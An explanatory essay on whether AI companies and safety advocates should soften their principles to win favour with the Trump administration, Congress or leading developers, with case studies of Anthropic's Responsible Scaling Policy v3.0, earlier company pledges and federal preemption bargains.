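# Should AI companies and safety advocates bend their principles to win favour with governments or the leading developer?

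## What the question is and whom it concerns

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and people who campaign or do research to make it safe, depend on others who can help or hurt them. Governments buy AI systems, regulate them and punish the firms that make them. The few companies with the most capable models choose whom to hire and fund, and who may test a model before its release. People with this power prefer to hear some things over others, and anyone who needs something from them has to decide how far to oblige.

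Suppose an advocate who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone asks to see a senator who will help write the next AI bill. His aide offers her half an hour next week if she drops the word "extinction", which makes the senator think of films. If she agrees, she can make her case to someone who can change the law; otherwise the half-hour probably goes to a company lobbyist.

She and the senator are invented, but people at the centre of the field do talk this way. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. So the aide is asking her to be more delicate than some of the people who build the systems, though he is not asking her to lie. Whether she gives anything up depends on what she says instead, and to judge that we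 need to define a few terms.

### The terms

A principle, here, is a limit or duty that an organisation has said it will keep even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. A company that says it will not release a model above some level of danger until it has certain safeguards has stated a principle. A position is a view on a particular policy or practice, and it may change with evidence without anyone giving up a principle. For example, a group could reasonably favour preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject) in spring, then oppose it in autumn after reading the revised bill.

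Accommodation means changing what one says, asks for or does in order to win or keep the favour of someone with power. A group that revises its policy to get a meeting is accommodating, but a group that makes the same revision because it changed its mind is not. The term is neutral, since some accommodation is clearly sensible.

A powerholder is a government, official or party that can currently reward or punish the organisation, so elections can change who counts as one. A leading developer is a company that has some of the most capable AI models and that others depend on for jobs, money or access.

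The safety community is an informal group of researchers, advocates, funders and evaluators who work to reduce severe risks from AI, both inside and outside AI companies. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy in the United States, describes a political faction that overlaps with this community. Members of that faction hold that advanced AI could be catastrophic, that the leading companies need binding rules now, and that both parties have to treat the issue as their own. Anthropic, itself a leading developer, gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the faction's main political network. So someone in the safety community may work for, receive money from and criticise the same company.

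### Five steps from emphasis to deception

Back to the half-hour with the senator. The advocate has agreed to the aide's condition, and the meeting can go in several ways.

1. Changing emphasis. She opens with cyberattacks by AI agents, which do worry her, and leaves the word out. When the senator asks how bad things could get, she tells him.
2. Staying silent on a belief. She has decided beforehand that extinction will not come up. When the talk drifts towards it she changes the subject, and the senator leaves thinking that hacking is the worst she fears.
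3. Asking for less than one thinks is needed. She believes that only a licensing system would do. She asks for mandatory incident reports, because the aide has told her that those could pass.
4. Withdrawing a promise. Her group has told its members that it will never endorse a bill that overrides stronger state laws. The senator's bill does exactly that, and she endorses it.
5. Saying what one does not believe. The senator asks whether she is one of those people who think AI will kill us all. She says no.

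Changing emphasis is ordinary persuasion. Every speaker selects what to say, and one who picks the true points most likely to interest a listener does him no wrong, provided he can get the rest by asking. Outsiders can also find a change of emphasis hard to interpret. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports an interview after the midterm elections in which Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, spoke of "common sense safeguards" and the urgency of "catastrophic risk". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told WPXI that the companies themselves see a good chance that human life will end if they succeed. A listener can't tell from those two remarks alone whether Steinhauser fears less than Russell does or has just chosen milder words.

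An advocate who tells a senator "no" when the answer is yes is deceiving him. The advocate has deliberately given him a false belief, and the senator will vote based on it.

Most real disputes are about staying silent, asking for less and withdrawing promises, because a decent person can defend each of these in some cases but not in others. Nobody can tell an official everything she believes in half an hour, but a senator who invites someone in as an expert on AI risk will assume that she has named the largest risk she sees. If she knows this and leaves that risk out, she misleads him much as a lie would.

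Asking for less has a better reputation, and mostly deserves it, because legislatures depend on compromise and people who hold out for the ideal bill often get no bill. But a senator may assume the advocate thinks the request would be enough. The advocate can prevent this by saying that the bill is worth passing but that she doesn't think it is enough. If she leaves this out to keep the mood pleasant, she is again staying silent about something she believes.

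Promises differ from other principles because people have already acted on them. Members joined and employees took jobs because of them, and an official may have held off writing a rule. But a promise can turn out to be foolish, or circumstances can change, and keeping it may then do more harm than dropping it. In that case the organisation owes people notice and the true reason, which it will want to hide if it dropped the promise to please somebody.

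The steps are ordered roughly by how far people's words or actions depart from what they believe or have promised, not by how much harm results. A company that abandons a safeguard millions of people rely on may do far more harm than an advocate who tells one senator a small lie.

### Three deciders

The same request lands differently on a company, an advocacy group and an evaluator, because they owe different things to different people.

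A company has duties to its owners, staff and customers, and to the people its products could injure. It also wants contracts, permission to sell, acceptable rules and freedom from investigation, all of which powerholders can grant. These favours can be very large. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) follows the case of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated a close relationship with President Donald Trump, and in December 2025, after months of his lobbying, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When Huang resigned over a scandal in November 2026, Trump pressed the board directly, and it reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia was lobbying for a commercial interest it had all along, so it gave up no principle. The case shows that a friendly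 president can do a lot for a company, but also that the benefit can be short-lived. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted the shipments. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate its leadership, and the company is looking for Democratic lobbyists.

Outsiders rely on the limits an AI company publishes, so the step to watch for is the company withdrawing one of those promises. Nobody expects its lobbyists to volunteer doubts about its product, but silence also matters when only the company has the facts, such as the results of its own safety tests.

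An advocacy group wants meetings, a sponsor for its bill and a seat at the hearing. It also owes an honest account of the danger, and of what would reduce it, to its supporters and the public it speaks for. It can lose access by offending people in power, but if it goes too far to please them, people may stop believing that its statements are its real opinion, and the access is worth little without that trust. How far it can compromise depends on its purpose. Steinhauser's group wants to pass particular bills, among them the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the most powerful systems to have a working shutdown, so settling for a weaker clause is part of its job. Irreplaceable, a new group modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, wants a halt to all frontier AI development. It could support a reporting law as a first step, but it would be abandoning its purpose if it stopped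 asking for the halt.

An evaluator or research institute tests or studies AI systems and publishes its findings. It wants access to models, data and staff, and usually money as well. Its position is the most exposed because of access dependence, which means that it needs a company's or government's permission to do its work and may lose that permission if it is critical. Its duty is also the strictest, because its findings are all it produces and readers cannot run the tests themselves. Leaving out a bad result spoils those findings, whereas an advocate who leaves out an argument has only made a tactical choice.

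Government evaluators face the same problem, though they answer to a different authority. The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that lawmakers will ask how the centre's mission has changed and how turnover in leadership and staff has affected its independence. The new name may reflect only a change in emphasis. It would be more serious if the centre tested less or published less of what it finds, so lawmakers should ask about both.

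### Who holds power in December 2026

Joe Biden's administration obtained safety promises from the AI industry in July and September 2023, issued an executive order on AI oversight and called on Congress to develop its own policies. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* recounts. A company that had worded its promises to suit Biden's administration faced one with different preferences less than two years later.

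Trump's administration favours what he calls self-policing. In September, when the heads of several AI companies were asking for more caution, he answered that all the country needed was a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with him on internal controls and outside audits. Biden had also relied on voluntary promises, but his officials wanted legislation to follow. Trump's accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its terms into law, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

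On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, and Crowell & Moring advise government contractors to be ready to adapt. A research institute that uses the new term in a grant application is at most changing its emphasis. A "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is also to consult public interest groups as well as companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

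Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January. CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset* projects that Democrats will then hold the House of Representatives by 260 seats to 173. Louisiana will fill the other two seats in run-offs on December 12 (Yoon 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*). Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1, and House Democrats have nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker.

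These majorities are large but cannot make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats need at least four Republicans. Schumer has said that his party will discuss changing this rule, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. On December 1 he was instead talking about making deals with the Democrats, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

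An advocate who wants a federal law therefore has to persuade people who dislike one another, and wording that pleases one office may irritate another. She has openings in both parties. Schumer's office calls AI a top priority, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told WFTV that he hopes for common ground on "catastrophic risk". Lawmakers have not agreed on preemption, and companies and advocates will probably come under the most pressure to trade on that issue. Lau and colleagues expect the states, 30 of which will have Democratic governors, to move faster than Congress.

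The question also concerns the AI companies. Those that met administration officials on December 3 to set dates for carrying out the accord were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nvidia's power comes mainly from its chips. The other five build frontier models, SpaceX through Elon Musk's xAI, and are the leading developers the safety community mostly has to deal with. These developers need the government's goodwill, and evaluators, academics and many advocates need the developers' goodwill. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask these companies how they test models before release and monitor them afterwards. The evaluators who have tested those models are the outsiders best placed to check the answers, but an evaluator who testifies frankly may need the same company's permission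 to test its next model.

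## How to tell whether a position was changed to win favour

Whether a change counts as accommodation depends on why the organisation made it, which outsiders can't see. But they can compare its old and new promises, and look at when it switched, what reasons it gave and what else it was doing at the time. This evidence is often enough to rule out some explanations, but seldom enough to be sure of the one that remains.

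### A procedure

A reader can start by comparing two dated texts, the last one before the change and the first one after it. Press reports usually cover only the most striking difference, and the organisation's own summary can lack detail. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable, ends with a log of past revisions. The log describes a minor revision from May 2025 in a full paragraph, but covers the February 2026 rewrite, by far the largest, in two sentences, one of which just points to a blog post. If the text was a web page, an archived copy may be the only record of the old version.

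The next step is to list what the organisation removed, weakened and added. People who suspect a retreat tend to skip the additions, which may include something more useful than the promise they replaced. It also helps to note what stayed the same, especially commitments that are expensive to keep.

The next step is to collect the reasons given for the change, from the official announcement, interviews, posts by staff and leaked messages. If these sources conflict, the official reason may be incomplete.

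The last step is to weigh four explanations against each other.

An organisation that changes its position because of new evidence should be able to name that evidence, and the change should follow from it. If a company finds that its model is useless for making viruses, it has a reason to relax its safeguards against that use, but the finding gives it no reason to relax its security against theft.

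A company that cites competition as its reason for dropping a limit is claiming that the limit had come to put it at too great a disadvantage because rivals didn't share it. If this is the true reason, the company should be willing to restore the limit once its rivals accept it too.

Commercial interest covers changes that make or save money whatever rivals do, such as selling to a customer the company used to refuse.

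If an organisation changed its position to court a powerholder, either he wanted the change or the organisation guessed he would like it. The organisation would then probably drop things he dislikes, even if they were easy to keep, and might bring them back when he leaves office.

Several of these can be true at once. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the change follow a change of power? This is suggestive but weak, because companies revise their policies often and some revisions will fall just after an election by chance.
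2. Did the organisation publish its reasons when it made the change? If evidence persuaded it, it has every incentive to show the evidence. Silence may mean that the real reason is embarrassing, or only that nobody thought to write a statement.
3. Would it have made the same change under a different government? Nobody can rerun history, but the same company or a close rival may have done something similar under the previous president.
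4. Did it keep anything costly, particularly anything the powerholder objects to? An organisation that is trying to please an official doesn't usually pick a fight with him in the same month.

### The promises of 2023

The White House commitments of 2023 are a good first case because the government that asked for them has since lost power. They were voluntary public promises that no law enforces. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises covered eight subjects, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated images and sound, and guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so a new president did not release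 them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, based on the commitments' wording, and gave a company a point for each question if they could find evidence it had published by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

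These scores partly measure how willing a company is to publish. The companies had promised public reporting on only one of the eight subjects, and a firm with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some signatories hardly develop models. So a zero for weight security shows only that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company protected its weights. That is still a problem, because a company can quietly stop keeping a promise that nobody can check.

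The evidence Wang and colleagues used also ends about three weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, so it can't show how companies responded to him. Anyone who answered the same 30 questions using documents from 2026 could compare the results with this baseline to see which practices the companies had stopped reporting since the government changed.

Some early signs came after Trump won the election, when FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would stick to their voluntary AI commitments (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI replied that it was committed to working with Trump's administration as it had with Biden's, which doesn't answer the question. IBM used its reply to argue against mandatory outside audits. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

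By March 2025, about six weeks after the inauguration, Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 commitments from its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that a watchdog group called The Midas Project noticed the removal, and that Anthropic appears to have given no notice. The missing pledges included sharing information about AI risks with government and industry, and researching bias and discrimination. A separate set of pledges, on AI-generated sexual images, stayed up. Anthropic then said that it still stood by the 2023 commitments and would add a section to the site showing how its work matched them.

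The timing and the lack of a published reason look bad. The choice of pledges also partly fits an attempt to win favour, since Trump's officials regarded much of the work on AI bias as left-wing politics. But if Anthropic's reply was sincere, it had stopped advertising its pledges without withdrawing them, which is a change of emphasis. Showing anything worse would require evidence that the company went on to do less research on bias or share less about risks.

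### Weapons, rivals and Gulf money

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it promised not to pursue, including weapons. It deleted the list in February 2025, two weeks after Trump's inauguration. Its executives explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

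Commercial interest seems to explain Google's change of position better than an attempt to win favour, although the date suggests the latter. The Pentagon is a large customer, and Google's rivals were already willing to serve it. OpenAI had dropped its own general ban on military uses in January 2024, while Biden was president, so Google might well have done the same under a Democrat. It's hard to be more definite when the government is both the customer and the powerholder.

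OpenAI's case is easier to judge because the company stated its reason in the text. In April 2025 it added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's RSP, that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks really had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause appeared three months after Trump took office, but Anthropic had added a similar one to its own policy in October 2024, three weeks before the election, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Competition therefore explains the clause better than the change of president does.

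In July 2025 Wired reported on a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He said this would probably enrich dictators and that he was not happy about it, but he thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money. Amodei had publicly argued that democracies must keep ahead of authoritarian states in AI. He told staff that accepting purely financial investment was different from letting such states control the technology.

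Whether or not the reader accepts that distinction, the motive is fairly clear. Amodei wanted capital from the Gulf states to keep up with rivals. The memo is an odd case for the question about published reasons, because he gave franker reasons than most press releases do but wrote them only for his employees.

### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades the leading AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. They organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator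 should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. (The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ and its table a C. Its score of 2.28 is just below what a C+ normally requires.)

The finding on pledges matters more than the grades for judging changes of position. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. The institute also found that the same four companies had reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, under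 both presidents.

The institute wants to influence the companies it grades, and it recommends, for example, that Anthropic reverse its retreat. Its indicators include whether a company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the panellists share the institute's worries, and it reports Mistral's complaint that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see whether one harsh marker lowered a company's grade. It also admits that it can't verify what companies say about themselves.

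All this is a good reason to be careful with the grades, which are judgments. It casts much less doubt on the finding about pledges, because a sceptic can compare the old and new policies. But the index is weak evidence of motive. The four companies compete with one another and also answer to the same president, so if they retreat together, the cause could be competition or the president's influence. Telling these causes apart requires a close look at a single company.

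### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP on February 24, 2026, and version 3.1 on April 2. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise that came with the original policy of September 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic has applied ASL-3, which is mainly meant to stop people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, since May 2025.

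The table compares version 3.0 with the versions just before the change. It draws on the policy and on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, with an exception if a rival is pressing ahead without them | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards and it needs to catch up |
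| Theft of weights by hostile states | Protection required at a higher capability level | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | No such case promised, and a higher threshold: a model that fits two years of AI progress into one |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Required |
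| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, also covering some models used only inside the company, with outside review in certain cases |
| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

The old promise always had an exception. A 2023 clause let Anthropic loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened this to cover any rival that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say version 3.0 changed the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were lax. It now starts with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it is clearly ahead.

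Anthropic (2026) explained the change at length and named three problems. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds its main argument, that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace and everyone may end up less safe.

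Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He describes it mainly as a correction of design flaws. The old policy made it very burdensome for the company to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, and he thinks this was starting to distort the company's assessment of its own risks. He also says he had known for some time that the prospects for regulation were weak.

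**New evidence** explains part of the change. Anthropic learned that its tests couldn't settle whether a model was dangerous, even after it had supported a long laboratory trial. But this doesn't show that the models are any safer. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as saying that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. That is a good reason to change what triggers a pause, but not to give up the pause altogether. Karnofsky answers that if one company stopped on ambiguous evidence, most people would see it as crying wolf.

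Competition explains the change better. It is the policy's central argument, and the new text sets out when Anthropic would delay again. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The critics complain that Anthropic had promised to withstand this pressure, and they mostly don't deny that the pressure exists. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them like Ulysses to the mast. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. A third objection was that a company that can rewrite its commitment whenever it likes hasn't committed to anything. Karnofsky replied that he had always written about such policies as having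 escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

Critics also ask why, if careless rivals are the problem, Anthropic doesn't campaign harder for rules that would bind all of them. Williams and Freund share this criticism, but on balance they prefer the new policy because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave a promise in place and not follow it.

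**Commercial interest** is hard to distinguish from sincere worry about careless rivals, because a pause costs the company money either way. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) reports that Anthropic was racing OpenAI at the time to sell AI tools to businesses. A LessWrong commenter complained that hardly anyone had mentioned the personal stakes: a stock market listing would make Amodei a billionaire, and Karnofsky too through his wife, Anthropic's president.

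We can learn a little more from the promises Anthropic could easily have made but didn't. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have let a rival get far ahead, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out. The company may simply have wanted flexibility.

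Many people at the time suspected that Anthropic was **courting a powerholder**. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the company announced the change on the same day news broke of pressure from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the two were unrelated, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic rolls back safety protocols*. The company would probably say that whether or not it was true, so the four questions are a better test.

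- Timing. Trump had been back in office for 13 months. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the idea is much older than Hegseth's ultimatum. That year does begin soon after Trump's return, but also soon after Karnofsky joined the company full-time.
- Published reasons. Anthropic gave them in detail on the day. It gave no advance notice, however, since the new policy took effect as soon as it appeared, and anyone who had relied on the old promise learned of its end when it was already gone.
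- A different government. Anthropic had already widened its escape clause under Biden, so it would probably have done something like this under any president who left AI unregulated. If a president had made every developer adopt the same safeguards, the company would have lost its main argument. The government did influence the decision, then, but by failing to regulate.
- Anything costly kept. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which sometimes block legitimate customers by mistake, and in the same week it refused Pentagon terms that would have removed two of its limits on military use. Those limits were what Hegseth wanted. A company eager to please him would have given them up, and he would have gained little from a change to its rules on pausing.

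As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic did not write version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to win favour. But it still gave up a principle. It had let people believe that it would hold to a limit even at a disadvantage, and it withdrew the limit when the disadvantage began to look serious. Whether it was right to do so depends on whether a pause by one company would have made anyone safer, which Karnofsky and his critics still dispute. The change has also made people trust the company less. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but none that would much interfere with its business plans.

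### Yielding to rivals and yielding to governments

Pressure from a rival and pressure from an official work differently, so it matters which one led a company to drop a safeguard, even though the safeguard is gone either way.

An official can reward a company for weakening a promise and then come back with more demands. If a threat has won him one concession, he has learned that threats can work on the company, and he may try another. A rival doesn't apply this kind of pressure, since OpenAI asks Anthropic for nothing and won't reward it for weakening a promise.

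A company that yields to competition can also say what would change its mind. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that the major developers in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. This is easy to endorse because the conditions are so hard to meet, but it is what one would expect if competition is the real obstacle. A company that changed its position to please an official would return to its old position when the official left office, but it can hardly say so before then.

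The difference matters most for what the public is told. A developer that sees no acceptable way to stop may still admit that its models are dangerous. Anthropic's new risk reports, for example, are supposed to explain why it is going ahead and how large the remaining risk is. If Anthropic were courting an official who thinks such talk is alarmist, it would have a reason to play down the danger, which would deprive the public of the warning as well as the safeguard.

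Competition is a convenient excuse because every developer can point to another one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a system without them, and Anthropic will adopt the strictest ones only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If each company waits for the others, they can all end up with weaker safeguards than any of them says it wants. One way to test the argument is to ask which rival has released what, and which safeguard was missing. Anthropic changed its policy before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. It wrote in the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

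## What accommodation can gain

An organisation that changed its position to please someone may have been right to do so. People who want AI made safer mostly want laws and publicly funded testing, which only those in office can provide. In the United States, from January 2025, those in office were Donald Trump and a Republican Congress. An advocate who disliked them could wait for their successors, but developers release several generations of models in two years. If she thinks the danger is close, she has more reason than most lobbyists to take what she can get now.

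Suppose a strict law would remove 50% of the risk from the next generation of models but has a 10% chance of passing, while a weak law would remove 20% of the risk and has a 50% chance. On average, campaigning for the strict law would remove 5% of the risk, and campaigning for the weak one would remove 10%. These numbers are invented, but many real choices are similar, and an advocate who insists on the strict law may feel principled while doing less good.

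The value of a weak law also depends on whether lawmakers can build on it later or whether it stops them from passing something better. The lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives an argument on each side. If AI turns out to need serious regulation, the federal government will have to do most of it, and it can't build the expertise in a few months. Even a modest law is therefore worth having early, because a later official who takes the risks seriously will find staff and legal powers already in place. But federal laws are so hard to pass that a decent law from 2026 might stay in force indefinitely, even as advances in AI make it outdated.

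Refusing to deal also has a drawback, because the other parties negotiate anyway and have little reason to protect the absent group's interests.

Compromise is also a fair way to treat people who disagree. Many opponents of AI regulation sincerely believe that fifty sets of state rules would hold back a technology that could cure diseases. Their votes count as much as anyone's, and an advocate who makes concessions in return for their support isn't corrupt.

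### The bargain over state laws

In autumn 2025 Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a draft federal law in *Be It Enacted*, a piece in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The law would require developers that spend heavily on AI research to tell the public how they test for and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, which describes how they intend a model to behave, along with any changes they make for children.

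In return, for three years, states could not pass new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Ordinary state law, such as consumer protection and civil rights law, would still apply to AI. The duties on companies would continue after the bar on new state laws lapsed.

Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, endorsed the idea a week later but thought Ball was offering too little. California had just passed SB 53, a law that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans, and safety advocates were unlikely to make concessions for the same requirement in federal law. Leicht thought they would need at least light testing of models before release, or basic regulation of the companies. In exchange, they would accept preemption that reached well beyond frontier safety, and would not add rules on other harms to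 the federal law.

The accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly with few rules, would have given up their hope of avoiding federal regulation. Safety advocates would have given up state laws that their allies wanted, in return for laws that mattered mainly to themselves. They had just worked with those allies, who included child-safety groups, trade unions and populists of both parties, to help defeat a ten-year moratorium on such state laws. The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

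Some allies opposed such trades. Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a letter from a coalition of whistleblower groups that wanted a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers but would not accept preemption in exchange. They pointed out that the trade would undermine itself, because protecting employees who report violations helps only if there are laws for their companies to violate.

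Leicht answered that the coalition was good at blocking things but would be little help in passing anything on frontier safety. A union that cares about jobs has no reason to risk a jobs bill for a clause on testing models. If somebody demands a cut when the bill is close to passing, that clause will probably be dropped.

Many advocates also thought that waiting would help them, because AI was unpopular and a Democratic Congress might offer better terms after the midterms. Leicht replied that growing public anger would weaken the accelerationists without strengthening the safety advocates, since voters were angry about jobs and children and hardly thought about catastrophic risk. He expected both camps to lose influence to politicians who understood the technology less well than either.

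There was also distrust. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed a $100 million election fund, Leading the Future, that looked likely to target safety advocates. A LawAI commentary criticised writers such as Ball for agreeing in principle that catastrophic risks needed targeted laws, then opposing the actual bills. Leicht granted that trust was low, and in a follow-up he told the accelerationists that they would have to stop attacking safety advocates if they wanted a deal. But he also thought the fund was a reason to settle, because it could warn congressional offices not to meet the safety groups and most offices would find it easier to comply.

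If the deal fell through, safety groups would have offended their allies for nothing, so Leicht proposed negotiating in private. Groups with close ties to the coalition need never endorse the deal, he wrote, and could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while letting congressional offices know that they wouldn't fight it. This is the worst part of his case. Private negotiation is normal, but a group that pretends to object after telling Congress it won't fight the deal is deceiving its allies. It would also be relying on dozens of congressional staff to keep the secret.

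### What became of the bargain

Ball's draft did not become law. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill without a meaningful federal standard, but gave up in December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the industry had overestimated its leverage and would have to offer far more next time. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

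In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had long wanted preemption, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had long wanted oversight, proposed something close to the bargain in a draft called the Great American AI Act. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but opposed it as written. It would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and he expected courts to read that phrase broadly enough to strike down some rules that had little to do with catastrophic risk. He worried even more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass over the following three years.

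The sponsors responded to the criticism in July by introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of the largest models. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had worried about the draft, called the new version the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objected that the bill's preemption had no end date and that it left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. After the midterms Trahan began rewriting the bill, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

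The table shows how the terms changed. It draws on Bullock, Ball's draft and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Proposal | What developers would have to do | What states could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Moratorium | Almost nothing | Regulate AI specifically, for ten years |
| Autumn 2025 | Ball's draft | Publish safety plans and model specifications | Pass new laws on developers in four areas, for three years |
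| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents, submit to outside audits | Specifically regulate the development of models, for three years |
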